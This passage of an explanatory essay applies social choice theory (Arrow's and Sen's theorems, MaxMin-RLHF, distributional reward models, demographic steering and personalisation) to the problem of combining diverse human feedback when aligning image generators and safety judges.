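Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, explains why switching to a better formula can't remove all such problems. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies to learning from human feedback. Suppose there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. Arrow proved that no rule for combining their rankings can have all these properties:

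- The group's ranking is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count fails the third condition, as the blurred copy shows. Majority voting between pairs satisfies the third condition but can produce a cycle, which violates the first.

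Some rules can still be better than others under the theorem. Each rule gives up something different, so a developer can ask which loss matters least instead of choosing at random. Removing near-copies from the dataset, for example, would have prevented B's artificial lead.

Some decisions also fall outside Arrow's theorem. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" has only two options, and majority voting between two options satisfies all four conditions. The theorem covers only rankings, so a developer could instead add up the benefits to each person. That would require measuring how strongly people feel on a scale that allows comparisons between them, which is hard. An image generator also doesn't have to choose one winner for everybody. It can draw the open square half the time and the trees half the time, or give each user the picture they prefer.

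### Separate scores and the worst-off group

Instead of pooling all the choices, a developer can fit one reward model to each group of raters. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, studied this for language models, using GPT-4 to simulate people with opposing tastes. They first measured how well a single reward model predicts each group's choices:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority's choices predicted correctly | Minority's choices predicted correctly |
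|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when the minority made up a third of users, the model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a single score fits a group worse when the group's preferences are more distinctive and its share is smaller. They call this an impossibility result, though it applies only to a single score, unlike Arrow's theorem.

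Their method works without data on anyone's race or age. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. In the experiment with two simulated groups, it had placed every user in the correct group after four rounds.

Separate scores don't determine what a single generator should draw, so Chakraborty and colleagues add a rule that protects the group served worst:

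$$\max_p\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[r_u(x,c)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. In each training round, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the model to raise that group's reward. *MPO* (2025) describes this rule as equivalent to using the weighted sum with weights chosen, at every point, to make the sum as low as possible, which puts all the weight on the group with the lowest reward.

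The max-min rule helped the simulated minorities. Across three pairs of groups, a model trained on a single score at a majority-to-minority ratio of 10 to 1 beat the original model in only 45% to 46% of comparisons judged by the minority's preferences. The max-min rule raised this to between 56% and 60% without worsening the majority's results. None of these experiments involved images. This test also used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, so it is better evidence that the rule helps minorities than of how much it helps.

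The rule can also demand large sacrifices for tiny gains. Suppose 90 people belong to one group and 10 to another, and there are three possible pictures:

| Picture | Reward for the 90 | Reward for the 10 | Average reward per person | Reward for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Z | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The averaging rule selects X, which serves the minority badly. The max-min rule selects Z, although moving from Y to Z takes 0.09 from each of 90 people and gives 0.01 to each of the other 10. Many people would choose Y, which neither rule selects.

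More basically, comparisons can't show which group is worst off. Choices determine only the differences between a group's scores, so the scores could all be too high, and the rule would then stop protecting that group. The developer has to choose a common starting point, such as each group's average reward under the reference model, and a common unit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a different remedy that doesn't sort raters into groups. Their reward model gives each option an average score and a spread, which is large when raters' choices were inconsistent. A cautious developer can then optimise a low percentile of the scores instead of the average. If one picture has an average of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has an average of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0, the second ranks higher on the average. At the fifth percentile, the first ranks higher, with 0.67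 against −0.44. Using the low percentile protects people who strongly dislike a picture without identifying them, but the spread may also come from careless answers. The method would also penalise a political cartoon that some people love and others hate.

### Steering by viewpoint and personal preferences

A single model can also take the viewpoint as an input, so the score becomes $r(x,c,g)$, where $g$ describes a group. The developer then doesn't need to train a separate model for each group, but still has to decide which viewpoint to apply to each picture.

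Rastogi and colleagues tested this using a version of Gemma about the size of ShieldGemma 2 as a judge model. They asked it to rate the DIVE pictures from the viewpoint of, for example, a woman in a particular age band and ethnic group. They measured the rank correlation between its ratings and the human ratings, which is 1 when both put the pictures in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Describing the group raised the correlation from 0.02 to 0.23. Adding examples of ratings did not raise it further.

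Even 0.23 is weak. If there were no ties, a judge model with that score would put about 62% of pairs of pictures in the same order as the raters, compared with 50% for guessing. People in the same group often disagree too, so no judge model could have come close to 1.

The improvement may also have little to do with the groups. The published prompts use a scale from 0 to 4, but only the version with a group includes the explanation that 0 means safe and 4 means very unsafe. That explanation could account for much of the rise. A better test would include it in every version, then check whether a model steered towards one group matches that group better than the others. The experiment also tested only a judge model, so it doesn't show that anyone can steer an image generator this way.

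Personalisation goes further by giving each user a separate score. Mushkani and colleagues suggest adding small "alignment layers" to a shared generator for particular users or groups, though they didn't test this. Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle, since the matrices added in AlignProp had 800,000 weights, which would take up less than 2 megabytes per user at two bytes each. Scarce data is a bigger problem. A user who has made 20 choices has revealed very little, so the program would have to fill the gaps with the choices of people who seem similar.

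For the picture of the square, personalisation works better than any pooled rule. The 51 people who prefer an open square get one and the other 49 get trees, so nobody has to accept a compromise. This assumes that the picture affects only the person who asked for it.

### Differences within groups

The DIVE results give good reason to doubt that one score can represent a demographic group. Black raters aged 18 to 27 were the most cohesive combination of age and ethnicity, yet their agreement was only 0.33 with one another and 0.24 with everyone else. For Black raters of all ages, the figures were 0.26 and 0.23. East Asian raters aged 44 or over agreed less with one another (0.19) than with others (0.23), so a shared score would represent them particularly badly.

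The labels can also be misleading. Rastogi and colleagues recruited their "East Asian" raters through Prolific's categories "East Asian" and "Middle Eastern". A developer who used these data to steer a model towards "East Asian" views would partly be using the views of people from the Middle East.

Grouping people by their choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, avoids such labels. But the developer has to choose the number of groups, and the method puts each person entirely in one of them. Someone who shares one group's taste in architecture and another's views on nudity would fit neither. Smaller groups would describe people better, but the developer would have fewer choices from which to learn each group's score.

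### People who never chose the picture

A personalised generator serves its user, but its pictures may harm someone else. The women whose photographs Grok altered hadn't asked for the pictures, and a better model of the users' tastes would have made the harm worse. People who see a picture on a poster or in a news feed haven't chosen it either. An architect in Montreal who prefers elegant steps could get a generator that always draws them, though the person who needs a ramp never uses the generator.

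In such cases, who the picture affects matters more than who typed the prompt. Rastogi and colleagues warn in their 2024 report that their ratings aren't enough to decide who is suited to judge which pictures. They recommend involving the groups a picture could harm, even if those groups don't give unusually high harm scores. For the DIVE prompt "Mexican men", that would mean asking Mexican men, but the study's five ethnic categories don't identify them.

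Giving such people a larger share of the vote may not be enough, because the majority can still outvote them. A stronger protection would let a person veto pictures of herself. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* describes a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen showing that a voting rule can guarantee such a right to at most one person if people may hold any preferences and the rule always follows unanimous ones. A developer who wants to give everyone a veto must therefore be willing to override even a unanimous preference in some cases, which a constraint can do.

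### Who sets the rule

Every remedy still needs a rule for combining judgements, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of raters. Suppose 30 people judge a picture, six from each of five ethnic groups, and eight call it unsafe, including five of the six Black raters. The picture would pass a majority vote of all 30, but it would fail under a rule that blocks a picture when most members of any one group call it unsafe.

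If any single rater could block a picture, false alarms would add up, as they do with a long list of written rules. If each of the 30 raters independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless picture, at least one will object 96% of the time.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use methods from social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine it. Developers can use the theory to show that one rule is sensitive to blurred copies and another can produce cycles, but not to establish that protecting a minority is worth a given loss to everyone else. Someone still has to make that judgement and should be able to defend it to the people it affects.

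Participation often stops before the criteria are combined. In Montreal, residents helped choose the six criteria, but the researchers decided to combine them by majority vote. They could have asked the residents how to combine them too, and the residents might have decided that no amount of comfort makes up for a park that some of them can't enter.
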